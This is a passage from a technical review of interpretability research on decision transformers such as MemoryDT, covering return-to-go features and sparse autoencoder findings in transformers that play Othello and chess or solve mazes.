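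| Instruction | Object on the left | Requested return | Turn expected | Recorded behaviour that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | High | Left | Unsure, often turns right to look back |
| Key | Ball | High | Right | |
| Ball | Key | High | Right | Reversing the instruction direction doesn't reverse the turn |
| Ball | Ball | High | Left | Responds to the instruction direction almost like a switch |
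| Key | Key | 0 | Right | Turns right 88% of the time; response may be linear |
| Key | Ball | 0 | Left | |
| Ball | Key | 0 | Left | |
| Ball | Ball | 0 | Right | One decoy key has far more effect than the other |

The last column combines observations from Bloom's first analysis of MemoryDT and from *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*. The look-back in the first row may also explain the failed reversal in the third. Bloom and Bailey concluded that MemoryDT only approximately follows the XOR rule, and suspected that it uses different mechanisms in different cases.

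No weighted sum of the three facts can produce the expected turns. Let $a$ be +1 for a key instruction and −1 for a ball, $b$ be +1 for a key on the left and −1 for a ball, and $c$ be +1 for a high return and −1 for a return of 0. The agent should turn left when $abc = 1$. Suppose that it turned left whenever

$$s = \alpha a + \beta b + \gamma c + \delta$$

was positive and right whenever $s$ was negative. Across the four cases that call for a left turn, each of $a$, $b$ and $c$ is positive twice and negative twice, so the four scores add up to $4\delta$. This sum must be positive. The scores of the four right-turn cases also add up to $4\delta$, but that sum must be negative, which is a contradiction.

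A later layer therefore needs features for combinations of facts. One MLP neuron can detect such a combination. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2)$ equals 1 when all three values are +1, and 0 in the other seven cases. Four neurons of this kind, one for each left-turn case, would be enough to control the turn. A network with several layers could also combine two of the facts first and add the third later. Each order would leave a different feature in the middle of the network:

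| Combined first | Intermediate feature | Cases in which it is active |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and targets | "The matching object is on the left" | Key instruction with key on the left, or ball with ball, at either return |
| Instruction and return | "Go to the key" | Key instruction with a high return, or ball with a return of 0, whatever the arrangement |
| Targets and return | "Turn left if the instruction is a key" | Key on the left with a high return, or ball on the left with a return of 0, under either instruction |

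"Go to the key" would be the most interesting result, because it would represent the agent's current goal separately from the instruction and the request. A dictionary could distinguish the three possibilities with only the eight cases as test data, but it would need to do so after the first or second layer, since a feature close to the output may represent only the turn. A feature active in just one of the eight cases would be harder to interpret, because the autoencoder might have memorised that case.

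### What changes inside MemoryDT

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Bloom gives one example of how the requested return affects the first attention head in the first layer. At a requested return of 0.90, state and action tokens attended to the first observation, which contains the instruction, and action tokens also attended to earlier actions. When he changed the request to 0, the state tokens still attended to the first observation, but the later return-to-go and action tokens now attended to the return-to-go token of the third timestep.

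The state tokens predict the action, but their attention in this head hardly changed. If the head contributes to the reversed turn, it probably does so indirectly, by writing information into return-to-go or action tokens that a later layer moves to the state tokens. One head in one episode is weak evidence, but it suggests looking for return features at action tokens as well.

The other limited evidence comes from activation patching. Bloom compared two runs with a key instruction and a key on the left, with requested returns of 0 and 0.90. The logit difference between left and right was −0.066 in what he called the clean run and −5.096 in the corrupted one, and he measured how much of this gap patching each component restored. Patching the MLP in layer 1 (the middle layer, counting from 0) restored 0.87 of the gap, or about 4.4 logits. Patching the last layer's MLP restored nothing, and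 Bloom wondered whether he had made a mistake.

If he patched each component's output separately, the middle MLP could have influenced the action without going through the last MLP, either directly through the residual stream or through the last layer's attention. The middle MLP's output would then be a good place to look for features that combine the return with other facts.

A more definite problem is that the labels of the two runs are probably reversed. Bloom says the clean run, with a logit difference of −0.066, had a requested return of 0. That difference would make left and right almost equally likely, but he also reports that the model turns right 88% of the time in this situation at a return of 0. The other run's difference of −5.096 fits much better. It makes right about 163 times as likely as left, so if right has a probability of 88%, left has about 0.5%, and the remaining 11%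 or so goes to the useless actions he observed at low returns. Likewise, −0.066 matches the model's uncertainty at a return of 0.90. The labels in his instruction-patching experiment, which started from the same run, would need the same correction. Reversing the labels would not change the size of the effect or the component responsible.

Once MemoryDT has turned towards a target, it generally walks forward, even if it would have been more likely to turn the other way one step earlier. A return feature could therefore remain active after the turn without affecting the next action. A test that averages over the whole episode would underestimate the feature's effect on the turn.

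### Why every return token has to change

Any reward in the Memory task ends the episode, so the return-to-go never changes while the agent is acting. When the agent reaches the turn, the model's context contains nine copies of the return-to-go, four of them in the padding. Changing one copy leaves eight others for the attention heads to read.

It also creates an impossible history. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, point out that the difference between successive returns-to-go is the reward the agent has just received:

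$$r_t = \hat{R}_t - \hat{R}_{t+1}$$

If an experimenter changes the requested returns from 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 to 0.9, 0, 0.9, the new sequence implies a reward of 0.9 followed by a penalty of 0.9. Neither can occur partway through an episode of the Memory task. The model might therefore change its action in response to the impossible rewards rather than the lower requested return. Switching a return feature on or off at a single token could cause the same problem.

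For tasks with frequent rewards, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, define a cleaner change, which adds the same amount $g$ to every return-to-go token in the context:

$$(\hat{R}_1 + g,\ s_1,\ a_1,\ \hat{R}_2 + g,\ s_2,\ a_2,\ \dots)$$

The differences between tokens, and so the implied rewards, stay the same.

Changing every return-to-go token at once doesn't show which ones the model uses, but a researcher could find out by then restoring the original activations at one token at a time. Wang and colleagues argue that, in theory, only the latest return-to-go matters for the next action, because the earlier ones add only information about past rewards. MemoryDT attends to the return token of the third timestep, which suggests that a trained network may use older ones anyway.

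### When the agent doesn't follow the request

Chen and colleagues found high correlations between requested and achieved returns in every task they tested, and the two matched almost perfectly on Pong and on the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Walker. Later studies have reported less favourable results.

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, requested seven evenly spaced returns in each task, from near the bottom to near the top of the range in the training data. They measured the average gap between requested and achieved returns on a scale where the lowest request is 0 and the highest is 100. On this scale, an agent that ignored the request and always achieved 50 would have an average error of 28.6. Some of their results were:

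| Task | Training data | Decision transformer | Their modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Recorded while an agent was learning | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Ant | Recorded while an agent was learning | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| HalfCheetah | One agent of medium skill | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Ant | One agent of medium skill | 37.3 | 26.3 |
| Pong | Recorded while an agent was learning | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| Qbert | Recorded while an agent was learning | 184.1 | 40.7 |

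When trained on data from a single agent of medium skill, the standard decision transformer did worse on HalfCheetah and Ant than an agent that always achieved 50. When trained on more varied data, it had a small error on HalfCheetah. Chen and colleagues' robot results also came from data recorded during learning, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. They do disagree on Pong. The Qbert figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 137.

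Tanaka and colleagues attribute the problem to attention. In a decision transformer trained on the varied Ant data, the first layer's state tokens attended mostly to other state tokens and very little to return-to-go tokens. Low attention doesn't prove that the return has little influence, since a token with a small attention weight can still contribute a long vector. But the agent's behaviour also suggested that the return had little influence. The agent kept collecting reward after it had reached the requested total, so the return-to-go fell far below zero.

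Their modified version processes the returns separately and uses them to rescale and shift the state and action vectors. Judging by the tables, its average error was about 45% lower in the locomotion tasks and about two-thirds lower in the Atari games. The introduction gives a smaller reduction for Atari and a larger one for locomotion, probably because it reports the remaining error as the reduction. The return might be harder to isolate with an autoencoder in this model, because rescaling changes the strength of many features at once instead of adding one direction. The modification hardly reduced the error on HalfCheetah with medium-skill data, which suggests that the error there came from the data.

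Yang and Zhang tested several newer variants, including this one, and still found a large gap between requested and achieved returns. On HalfCheetah, the agents hardly responded to the requested return. Yang and Zhang's method adds a separate estimate of how good each action is and penalises the model when a higher requested return leads to a worse action.

A model whose actions don't depend on the requested return will still have a return feature at its return-to-go tokens, because the requested return is part of the input. The feature would be easy to label but would not affect the agent's actions. Researchers should therefore plot achieved against requested returns before they look for return features, and choose a model whose achieved return changes with the requested one.

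Bloom made such a plot for Dynamic Obstacles. The curve was S-shaped, and the results were accurate for requested returns near −1, 0 and 1 but not between them. The training data contained no returns between −1 and 0. For low positive returns, Bloom blamed both the shortage of examples and the difficulty of reaching the goal after a particular number of steps when obstacles move at random. A commenter on *Decision Transformer Interpretability* objected that random delays should still average out to the right number. Bloom agreed that this might happen with unlimited data, but thought the model had seen too few examples and lost little by getting the timing wrong.

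One would expect an S-shaped curve from a model that sorts requested returns into a few groups. Bloom and Bailey mention unpublished results suggesting that MemoryDT can detect discrete ranges of the return, but give no details. If a dictionary found features for separate ranges, they could reflect real thresholds in the network, clusters in the training data, or an autoencoder that had divided up a smooth arc. Requesting many values between two clusters could help distinguish these explanations. If the features switch abruptly while the action probabilities change smoothly, the autoencoder probably created the division.

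### What else a return feature might represent

Even in a model that follows the requested return, a feature that correlates with the return may represent something else, such as the clumsy play of the more random agent in MemoryDT's training data. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a careful agent played a third of the episodes and succeeded in 95% of them, while the more random agent played the rest and succeeded in 30%. The more random agent would then have played 97% of the episodes with a return of 0, compared with 39% of the successful ones.

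Bloom observed behaviour that fits this. Once MemoryDT has left its usual route, its preferences at a requested return of 0 become much more spread out, as if it were imitating the random agent. But the 88% preference for the wrong target is harder to explain this way, because an agent playing randomly would not choose the wrong target so consistently. MemoryDT may therefore have one feature for the requested outcome and another for the style of play.

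Chen and colleagues provide more evidence that decision transformers may infer the source of their data. When they reduced the context to a single timestep, the score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong. Each state already included several recent frames, so lost motion information probably doesn't explain the drop. They suggested that the earlier steps help the model identify which policy to imitate, but they didn't test this.

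The return may also be a proxy for episode length. MemoryDT hasn't learned how the two are related, but other models might. For example, in locomotion tasks where a fall ends the episode, a low return may mostly indicate an early fall.

When rewards are frequent, a feature that appears to track the return-to-go may instead track progress through the episode. In the Ant episodes of Tanaka and colleagues, the return-to-go fell almost in a straight line, so a feature that only counted timesteps would correlate almost perfectly with it within any one episode. MemoryDT avoids this problem because its return is constant.

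A feature may also represent the return the model expects rather than the one the user requested. Chen and colleagues trained a modified decision transformer to predict returns in a task where the agent must pick up a key in the first room to earn a reward at a door in the third. Its estimated chance of success changed during the episode, and it attended to the moments when the agent picked up the key or reached the door. A standard decision transformer isn't trained to predict returns, but it might do so anyway if that helps it choose actions.

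Each of these possibilities calls for a different comparison:

| What the feature might represent | How to distinguish it from the requested return |
|---|---|
| The source policy | Keep the request fixed and replace a direct walk to the turn with one full of pointless actions |
| The length of the episode | Compare quick and slow failures, which have the same return of 0 |
| Progress | Compare different requests at the same timestep |
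| The expected outcome | Keep a high request after the agent has missed the key it needs |

A feature for the requested return should stay the same in the first, second and fourth tests and change in the third. The second test has to use recorded episodes and tokens near the end, because a slow failure may look no different at the start.

Wang and colleagues' design would make a useful control. Their transformer reads only observations and actions, so nothing inside it can depend directly on the requested return. The latest return-to-go is applied afterwards, rescaling and shifting the final vector before the action prediction. If an autoencoder found a "return feature" inside the transformer, the feature would have to represent something in the agent's history, such as its skill or progress. This design also outperformed a standard decision transformer on the locomotion tasks, so an agent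 can perform well without the return in its residual stream.

### Models that receive no return

Some models form estimates of future reward without receiving a return-to-go. The most detailed example is a language model. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B written accounts of simple decision tasks and looked for features that resemble a temporal-difference (TD) error. This quantity, central to many reinforcement learning algorithms, measures how much better or worse things turned out than expected:

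$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here $Q(s, a)$ is the estimated future reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If an action has an estimated value of 2, gives no immediate reward, and leads to a state with a value of 5, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 2 = 2.5$.

In the first task, Llama chose left or right twice in each episode and received points after the second choice. It completed 100 experiments of 30 episodes each, with random choices in the first seven episodes. Llama often learned the best route, while the smaller 8B version performed at about chance. A Q-learning model, which learns from TD errors, described Llama's choices better than one that used only immediate rewards (negative log-likelihoods of 2,729 and 2,864, where lower is better). A model that repeated past choices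 scored 5,745.

Demircan and colleagues then trained a separate autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 layers, using 18,000 activation vectors for this task. To produce more large TD errors, they included versions in which the rewards or the effects of the choices changed halfway through. The best-matching feature, in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of the fitted Q-learning model. Setting this feature to zero made Llama earn less and behave less like a Q-learner. Multiplying it by −10 weakened the correlations of later features with both Q-values and TD errors.

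The second task is the closest to how a decision transformer is trained. Llama read the moves and rewards of 50 Q-learning agents in a 5-by-5 grid and had to predict their next actions. It predicted the same moves less accurately when the researchers replaced the rewards with random ones, so it was evidently using the rewards. Features in several later layers correlated at 0.75 or higher with the agents' TD errors. Switching off four of these features, each in a different layer, clearly reduced prediction accuracy, while switching off four control features had very little effect.

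The third task had no rewards. Llama read 401 steps of a random walk through a network of 15 words arranged in three groups, and predicted the next word. TD errors can also drive learning about which places tend to follow one another. The best feature had a correlation of 0.60 with this kind of error, while the best correlation with a simpler measure of surprise was 0.18. Switching off the feature lowered prediction accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

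The interventions are stronger evidence than the correlations, because each reported correlation is the highest among many features, and a correlation of 0.58 explains only a third of the variance. But Demircan and colleagues used the features least correlated with the TD error as controls, and a rarely active feature would meet that condition while having almost no effect when switched off. A fairer control would be about as active as the TD feature. Each task also had its own autoencoders, so the study doesn't show that Llama uses one general TD feature.

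A decision transformer might need a different kind of feature. If one treats its return-to-go as the estimate of future reward, without discounting, the TD error is always zero:

$$r_t + \hat{R}_{t+1} - \hat{R}_t = r_t + (\hat{R}_t - r_t) - \hat{R}_t = 0$$

The return tokens therefore contain no surprise. A feature like those in Llama could arise only if the network itself estimated what the agent was likely to achieve. It could then compare this estimate with the requested return and represent, for example, that the user is asking for more than the situation allows.

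A behavioural clone, trained on the same recordings without returns, would help separate the two. Bloom had already trained some clones and proposed studying one alongside a decision transformer. A feature that appears in both models, such as a forecast of success, can't depend on the request. Robot policies offer a similar comparison. They receive an instruction but no return, so their features for success and failure must also come from what the robot sees and does.

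## What have sparse autoencoders found in transformers that play games or solve mazes?

A program can compute the true state of a board game or maze after every move, so researchers can check an autoencoder's features against known facts, which is rarely possible with text. Most of the transformers in these studies read moves or maze descriptions and, unlike decision transformers, receive no return as input. Researchers can still use them to measure how much of the known state an autoencoder recovers from a sequence, and to test whether its features affect the next move.

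### Scoring a dictionary against the board

The standard scores come from *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), which used two transformers of the same design, each with eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. One learned Othello, in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any line of the opponent's discs trapped between two of their own. It trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each token naming the square where a player places a disc. The other learned chess from written records of 16 million human games. Neither received a picture of the board.

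For each game, the researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders on the residual stream after the sixth layer, with 4,096 or 8,192 features each. The features tended to represent "my piece" and "your piece" instead of white and black, so the researchers used only the token just before each of white's moves to avoid handling both points of view. Many features responded only to a certain token, but others responded to a knight on f3 or to a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board.

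To measure this, Karvonen and colleagues listed yes-or-no properties such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 of them (64 squares and 12 kinds of piece) and Othello has 128. They treated a feature as "on" when it exceeded a set fraction of its highest activation, and compared it with each property using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is how often the property holds when the feature is on. Recall, $R$, is how often the feature is on when the property holds. The coverage score takes the best single feature for each property and averages their F1 scores. Board reconstruction lets features work together. It counts a property as present if any feature with at least 95% precision for that property is on, then calculates F1 for the whole board. The best results were:

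| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on an untrained transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Linear probes are trained on the correct answers, so their scores indicate how much information the activations contain. The autoencoders recovered most of that information without being given the answers, but seldom with one feature per fact. Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 100 positions, and each of three features responds to a different 30 of them and to nothing else. Each feature has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.3 and an F1 of 0.46. Together they have a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95, so the dictionary contains the information even though it has no single "knight on f3" feature.

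The untrained transformer is an important control because Bricken and colleagues still obtained easily labeled features after shuffling a language model's weights. In the board games, the untrained models scored far lower than the trained ones because the moves don't show where the pieces are.

*How GPT learns layer by layer* (Du, Hong and Imran, 2025) cites another report from 2024, in which Robert Aizi's autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in an Othello transformer. Such a low count can occur alongside a reconstruction score of 0.95, and may depend on whether a single autoencoder feature has to match a whole board-state property.

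Later papers have reused these scores. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) adopts the chess properties and the coverage score, and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses both scores to compare five autoencoder designs on chess. The five designs had similar best results, which tended to occur at an L0 of 150 or less. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found much larger differences in Othello, with reconstruction F1 ranging from 0.464 to 0.938 across eight designs at an L0 of roughly 220. The two findings are compatible because the chess comparison uses each design's best results, while the Othello comparison uses results at similar sparsity. Designs may rank differently at different L0 values.

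Cao and colleagues mainly wanted to detect illegal moves. They measured how far the activation moved from one token to the next, then compared the four steps starting at a suspect move with the four before it. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random illegal move scores higher than a random legal one. It was about 0.68 for the original activations and 0.75 for the codes of a Gated autoencoder, which decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Only some of the other designs improved on the original activations. A probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves reached 0.94, so the autoencoder is useful here mainly when there are no labelled examples.

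*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a stronger player, Leela Chess Zero, and mentions earlier work by Poupart (2024) on features associated with optimal and suboptimal lines of play. The recordings used to train a decision transformer also contain good and bad play, so researchers could make the same comparison there.

### Describing each Othello feature with a decision tree

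Zhang started with the features and looked for a rule to describe each one, whereas coverage starts with a list of properties and looks for matching features. The transformer in Zhang's thesis plays Othello on a 6-by-6 board and has six layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream. It was trained on 5.7 million random games, again with only the moves as input. In positions with $k$ legal moves, an average of 99.62% of the model's top $k$ predictions are legal.

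Zhang trained a JumpReLU autoencoder with 8,192 features on the residual stream after each layer. For each feature, a program then fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that predicts whether the feature is active. The tree could ask about roughly 700 facts, such as who occupies a square, which discs the last move flipped and which squares the players have already used. The table gives the share of features that a tree could predict almost perfectly, and the share with a looser threshold, calculated from Zhang's counts:

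| Layer | Features analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 617 | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| Second | 714 | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| Third | 663 | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| Fourth | 351 | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| Fifth | 460 | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| Sixth | 4,108 | 6.8% | 43.3% |

Zhang concluded that early layers contain simple facts and later ones more complex representations. The results with the strict threshold support this, but with the looser one, the share rises until the third layer and drops clearly only in the last. Features in the middle layers are therefore about as likely to have a rough description as those in the first layer, but less likely to have an exact one. Many of the exact descriptions are very simple, such as "nobody has played on square 16".

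For about 20% of the autoencoder features, neither a single tree nor a combination of 100 trees reached an F1 of 0.90. Zhang took this to mean that the list of 700 facts was incomplete. The same analysis reports that a single tree can explain 70.3% of features, which is hard to reconcile with the counts behind the table, where 49.8% of all the features have an F1 above 0.90.

The F1 scores may also be too high. Zhang sampled equal numbers of examples with the feature active and inactive, although many features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens, and a rule correctly classifies 99% of both the active and the inactive ones. The rule's F1 would be 0.99 on a balanced sample but 0.66 on ordinary games, where only half of the tokens that satisfy the rule would activate the feature.

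Another difficulty is how Zhang trained the autoencoders. The loss contained no reconstruction error. It rewarded accurate next-move predictions by the rest of the transformer and penalised the number of active features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next move}} + \lambda L_0$$

With the autoencoders in place, the model's legal-move accuracy stayed between 99.3% and 99.6%, so the features are enough to predict legal moves. But the autoencoder's output doesn't have to match the original activation, so a feature might reflect a way of producing the same predictions that the original model doesn't use.

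Zhang also ran six causal tests, all on one 32-move game. Four were on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. One of the two autoencoder tests used a third-layer feature that is active until a player plays on square 16. Setting the feature to zero reduced the probability of playing there by more than 90% at each of the 14 steps where the move was legal.

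The other test switched off ten fifth-layer features related to an opponent's disc on square 20. The probability of moves that would be legal only without that disc rose from 20.0% to 34.1%, while switching off an unrelated feature left it at 20.4%. The starting value is surprisingly high for moves that should be illegal. The result was clearer when the test was repeated with square 14, where the probability rose from 1.1% to 21.8%. These are strong effects for individual features, but they come from one game, so they don't show how often such interventions work.

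### Connections in a maze

The transformers in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* receive a complete description of a maze before they act. The description lists pairs of connected cells in random order. Each pair takes four tokens: a cell, a connecting sign, another cell and a semicolon. The start and the target come after the list, and the model must then write out the path between them. The researchers studied two six-layer models named Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their test mazes, respectively. Stan had a learned vector for each position in the sequence, while Terry used rotary encoding, which builds relative positions into the attention calculation.

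The researchers first examined attention and found that in the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attended from each semicolon to the two cells just before it. This would let each model gather the information about a connection at its semicolon. Stan's heads also split the cells in a checkerboard pattern, with one head attending mainly to "white" cells and another to "black" ones.

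They then trained autoencoders on the residual stream after this layer, with four times as many features as dimensions. About 21 features were active per token for Terry and 28 for Stan. To find which features represented a given connection, the researchers trained decision trees to predict from the sparse code at a semicolon whether the semicolon followed that connection. In Terry, one feature per connection was enough. Stan needed two, one for the specific connection and one that was active for every connection. The researchers suspect that Stan had not fully separated the maze from its position vectors. A second autoencoder trained on Stan produced the same arrangement.

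For Stan, the attention analysis matched the dictionary well. The researchers calculated the vector that the attention heads should write for each connection and compared it with the autoencoder's directions. The two were very similar, but only after the researchers subtracted 0.6 times the general feature, a multiplier they chose to maximise the similarity. In a second test, which needed no such adjustment, they replaced a head's output at a semicolon with its average from mazes without that connection, and the corresponding features changed in the same chessboard pattern. Terry's heads had no clear division of work to compare.

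Finally, the researchers changed the features and checked whether the model behaved as if the maze had changed. They added a connection by setting its feature to the highest observed value at every semicolon, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. In tests of 200 examples per connection, adding connections worked better than removing them. In Stan, adding connections succeeded in 35% of cases, while removing them never succeeded.

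Stan's failures are weak evidence for a general difference between activating and suppressing features. In the removal tests, the maze description had more connections than Stan could handle, so it failed regardless of the feature. The comparison therefore depends on Terry, where the two interventions also differed in size. A loop-free 6-by-6 maze that connects all its cells has 35 connections. Adding a feature changes the activations at all 35 semicolons, but removing one has almost no effect outside the semicolon where it was active. After a removal, the two cell tokens still contain the connection, and later layers could get it from there.

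In Zhang's result with square 16, setting one feature to zero had a large effect. That feature means "nobody has played here", so removing it is similar to adding the fact that someone has. The result is therefore consistent with the maze finding, even though the intervention removed a feature. In both studies, it was easier to change the model's behavior by adding a fact than by removing one, though neither study compared the two with interventions of equal size.

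Features in a spatial task can also reflect the input more than any reasoning about it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025) studied a transformer that looks for the shortest route through 100 points. They trained a TopK autoencoder on its encoder's final residual stream and found features for points on the outer boundary, points in dense clusters, and points on either side of a dividing line. The model receives each point's coordinates, and the outermost of 100 points spread evenly over a square usually lie near its edges, so a feature that only responded to extreme coordinates would look much like a boundary detector. Narad and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational and leave interventions to future work.

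### An agent that has to infer a hidden rule

The Game of Hidden Rules is closer to a decision transformer's task, because the agent acts, receives feedback and adapts. The agent sees nine objects and must place each in one of four buckets. A hidden rule assigns each shape to a bucket, and the agent learns only whether the game accepts each move. Tan and colleagues used two rules that differ for every shape, so one move is enough to tell which rule applies. For example, squares belong in bucket 2 under one rule and bucket 0 under the other.

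The transformer reads five tokens for each object (two coordinates, shape, colour and size), followed by the attempted move and its result. Its context includes up to eight earlier rounds, so it can reach about 480 tokens. The agent chooses its action at only three special marker tokens, where it predicts an object's horizontal coordinate, then its vertical coordinate, then the bucket. Tan and colleagues trained their autoencoder only on the activations at these markers.

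For each concept, such as "the agent chooses bucket 2", they then grouped all the features that were at least 80% precise and measured the group's recall, which is how often at least one of its features was active when the concept was present. Recall was 0.785 for shapes and 1.000 for buckets. The perfect recall is less impressive than it sounds, because the combined precision for buckets was only 0.513. If the agent used all four buckets equally often, each group would be active on about half of all decisions. With thousands of features, many rarely active ones could pass the 80% threshold and together cover every case.

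Some individual features seemed more informative. One was active when the agent began an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1, which succeeded about half the time. Tan and colleagues interpreted this as the agent testing one of the two rules. Another was active when the agent sent squares to bucket 2, which always succeeded in the examples. The researchers didn't switch any features on or off, so it isn't known whether either feature affects the agent's choice.

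The autoencoder's loss complicates the interpretation. Besides reconstructing the activation $h$, the sparse code $f$ had to predict the agent's action logits $\ell$ through an extra linear layer $G$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1 + \alpha\|\ell - G(f)\|_2^2, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

Consider a single feature with true strength $a$ that changes one logit by $g$ per unit of strength. If $G$ has learned this relationship, the loss for the feature is $(1 + \alpha g^2)(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at

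$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2(1+\alpha g^2)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$, a feature of strength 0.12 disappears if it has no effect on the logits. If $g = 10$, the penalty reduces its strength by only 0.014, so it survives. The extra loss therefore preserves features this weak only if they affect the action.

The extra loss could be useful in a decision transformer, where a rare but decisive fact may contribute little to the reconstruction error. But it also encourages the autoencoder to learn features for the chosen bucket, so finding them is partly a result of the training objective. Training another autoencoder with $\alpha = 0$ would show how many appear without the extra loss. Zhang's training has a similar bias, since it rewards only features that help predict the next move.

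The scores also don't show whether the agent represents the hidden rule. The concepts were shapes and buckets, and the two rules never assign a shape to the same bucket, so any pairing of shape and bucket identifies the rule the agent is following. Separating the rule from the action would require a feature that stays active across several moves under the same rule, whatever shape the agent picks next. The tokens that report whether a move succeeded would be a natural place to look for one, but Tan and colleagues' autoencoder never received them.

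### A chess model that imitates weaker players

Maia-2 predicts the move a human would make, given a chess position and both players' ratings. The ratings are something like the requested return in a decision transformer. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside the model when a user lowers the ratings. They used positions where Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake for weak players and the best move for stronger ones.

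They first trained linear probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. Average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept it varied by only 0.57 percentage points (standard deviation) between ratings. The model therefore represented a threat about equally well when it was going to ignore it. Jiao and colleagues then trained an autoencoder, picked the features most closely associated with each concept, and strengthened them. For comparison, they also strengthened random features and, in a separate experiment, retrained the model's output layer. The table gives the share of best moves:

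| Players' rating | Unchanged | Random features | Concept features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The researchers tuned the intervention strength for each concept and rating, but they did the same for the random features, so the difference between the two is good evidence that the concept features matter. The choice of positions makes the task easier, though. At the lower ratings, the model's usual move ignored the relevant concept 93.7% of the time, so giving it more weight was nearly always right. The test doesn't show what would happen in positions where a good player should ignore the threat.

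If decision transformers work in a similar way, lowering the requested return may leave the features for objects and their positions unchanged and affect only how later layers use them. This is plausible for MemoryDT, because it has to encode which target is right to reliably go to the wrong one at a requested return of 0. Researchers could test this by training a dictionary and comparing the features for the instruction at requested returns of 0 and 0.892. Results from Maia-2 can't show how decision transformers represent the requested return, because Maia-2's rating has no token of its own. The rating changes the attention queries, which determine where each position gets information from.

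### What carries over to interleaved trajectories

MiniGrid tracks the true state of the game, as a chess program does, so researchers could calculate coverage for a dictionary trained on MemoryDT. Coverage would be most informative for facts that are out of view, such as the instruction when the agent reaches the turn, because the observation token already lists the visible objects.

Common properties also need a baseline. The instruction is a key in about half of the episodes, so an always-active feature would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. That F1 is higher than the best average coverage in either board game, although the feature would contain no information. Properties such as "a white knight is on f3" are much rarer, so an always-active feature would score poorly on them.

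The Othello results provide little evidence about whether token types should share a dictionary, because nearly every token is a move. Each move token records what the player did, and the model has to calculate the new board. In a decision transformer, the action token records the move and the next state token shows its result, so the network has less need to calculate what a move does unless the result is out of view.

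The maze and hidden-rule models have several kinds of token, but the researchers concentrated on the positions where they expected the relevant information. In a decision transformer, the state token is the equivalent of Tan and colleagues' markers. The maze results are a reason to examine other tokens too. Both maze models stored connections at semicolons, which don't themselves describe the maze, and a decision transformer could similarly collect facts at return-to-go or action tokens.

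Decision transformers may also have a counterpart to Stan's pairs of features. A decision transformer that adds a learned vector for each timestep might represent an object with two features, a general one for the time or token type and another for the object. Changing only one of them could then have a weaker effect than expected, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the object doesn't matter.

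Cao and colleagues compared consecutive activations. In an interleaved sequence, neighbouring tokens have different types, so the distance between their activations would mostly reflect that difference. It would make more sense to compare each state token's activation with that of the previous state token.

Cao and colleagues also found that the first token in their Othello model had an activation of length about 300, compared with about 23 for the others, and they excluded it from their distance measurements. Its squared length is about three times the sum of the other 58 tokens' squared lengths in a game, so it could dominate an autoencoder's reconstruction loss. Without padding, the first token of a decision transformer is a return-to-go. If its activation were also unusually long, a dictionary for return-to-go tokens might use much of its capacity on that one position, and a feature that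 seemed to represent the requested return might only mark the start of the sequence.

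## What have sparse autoencoders found in robot policies?

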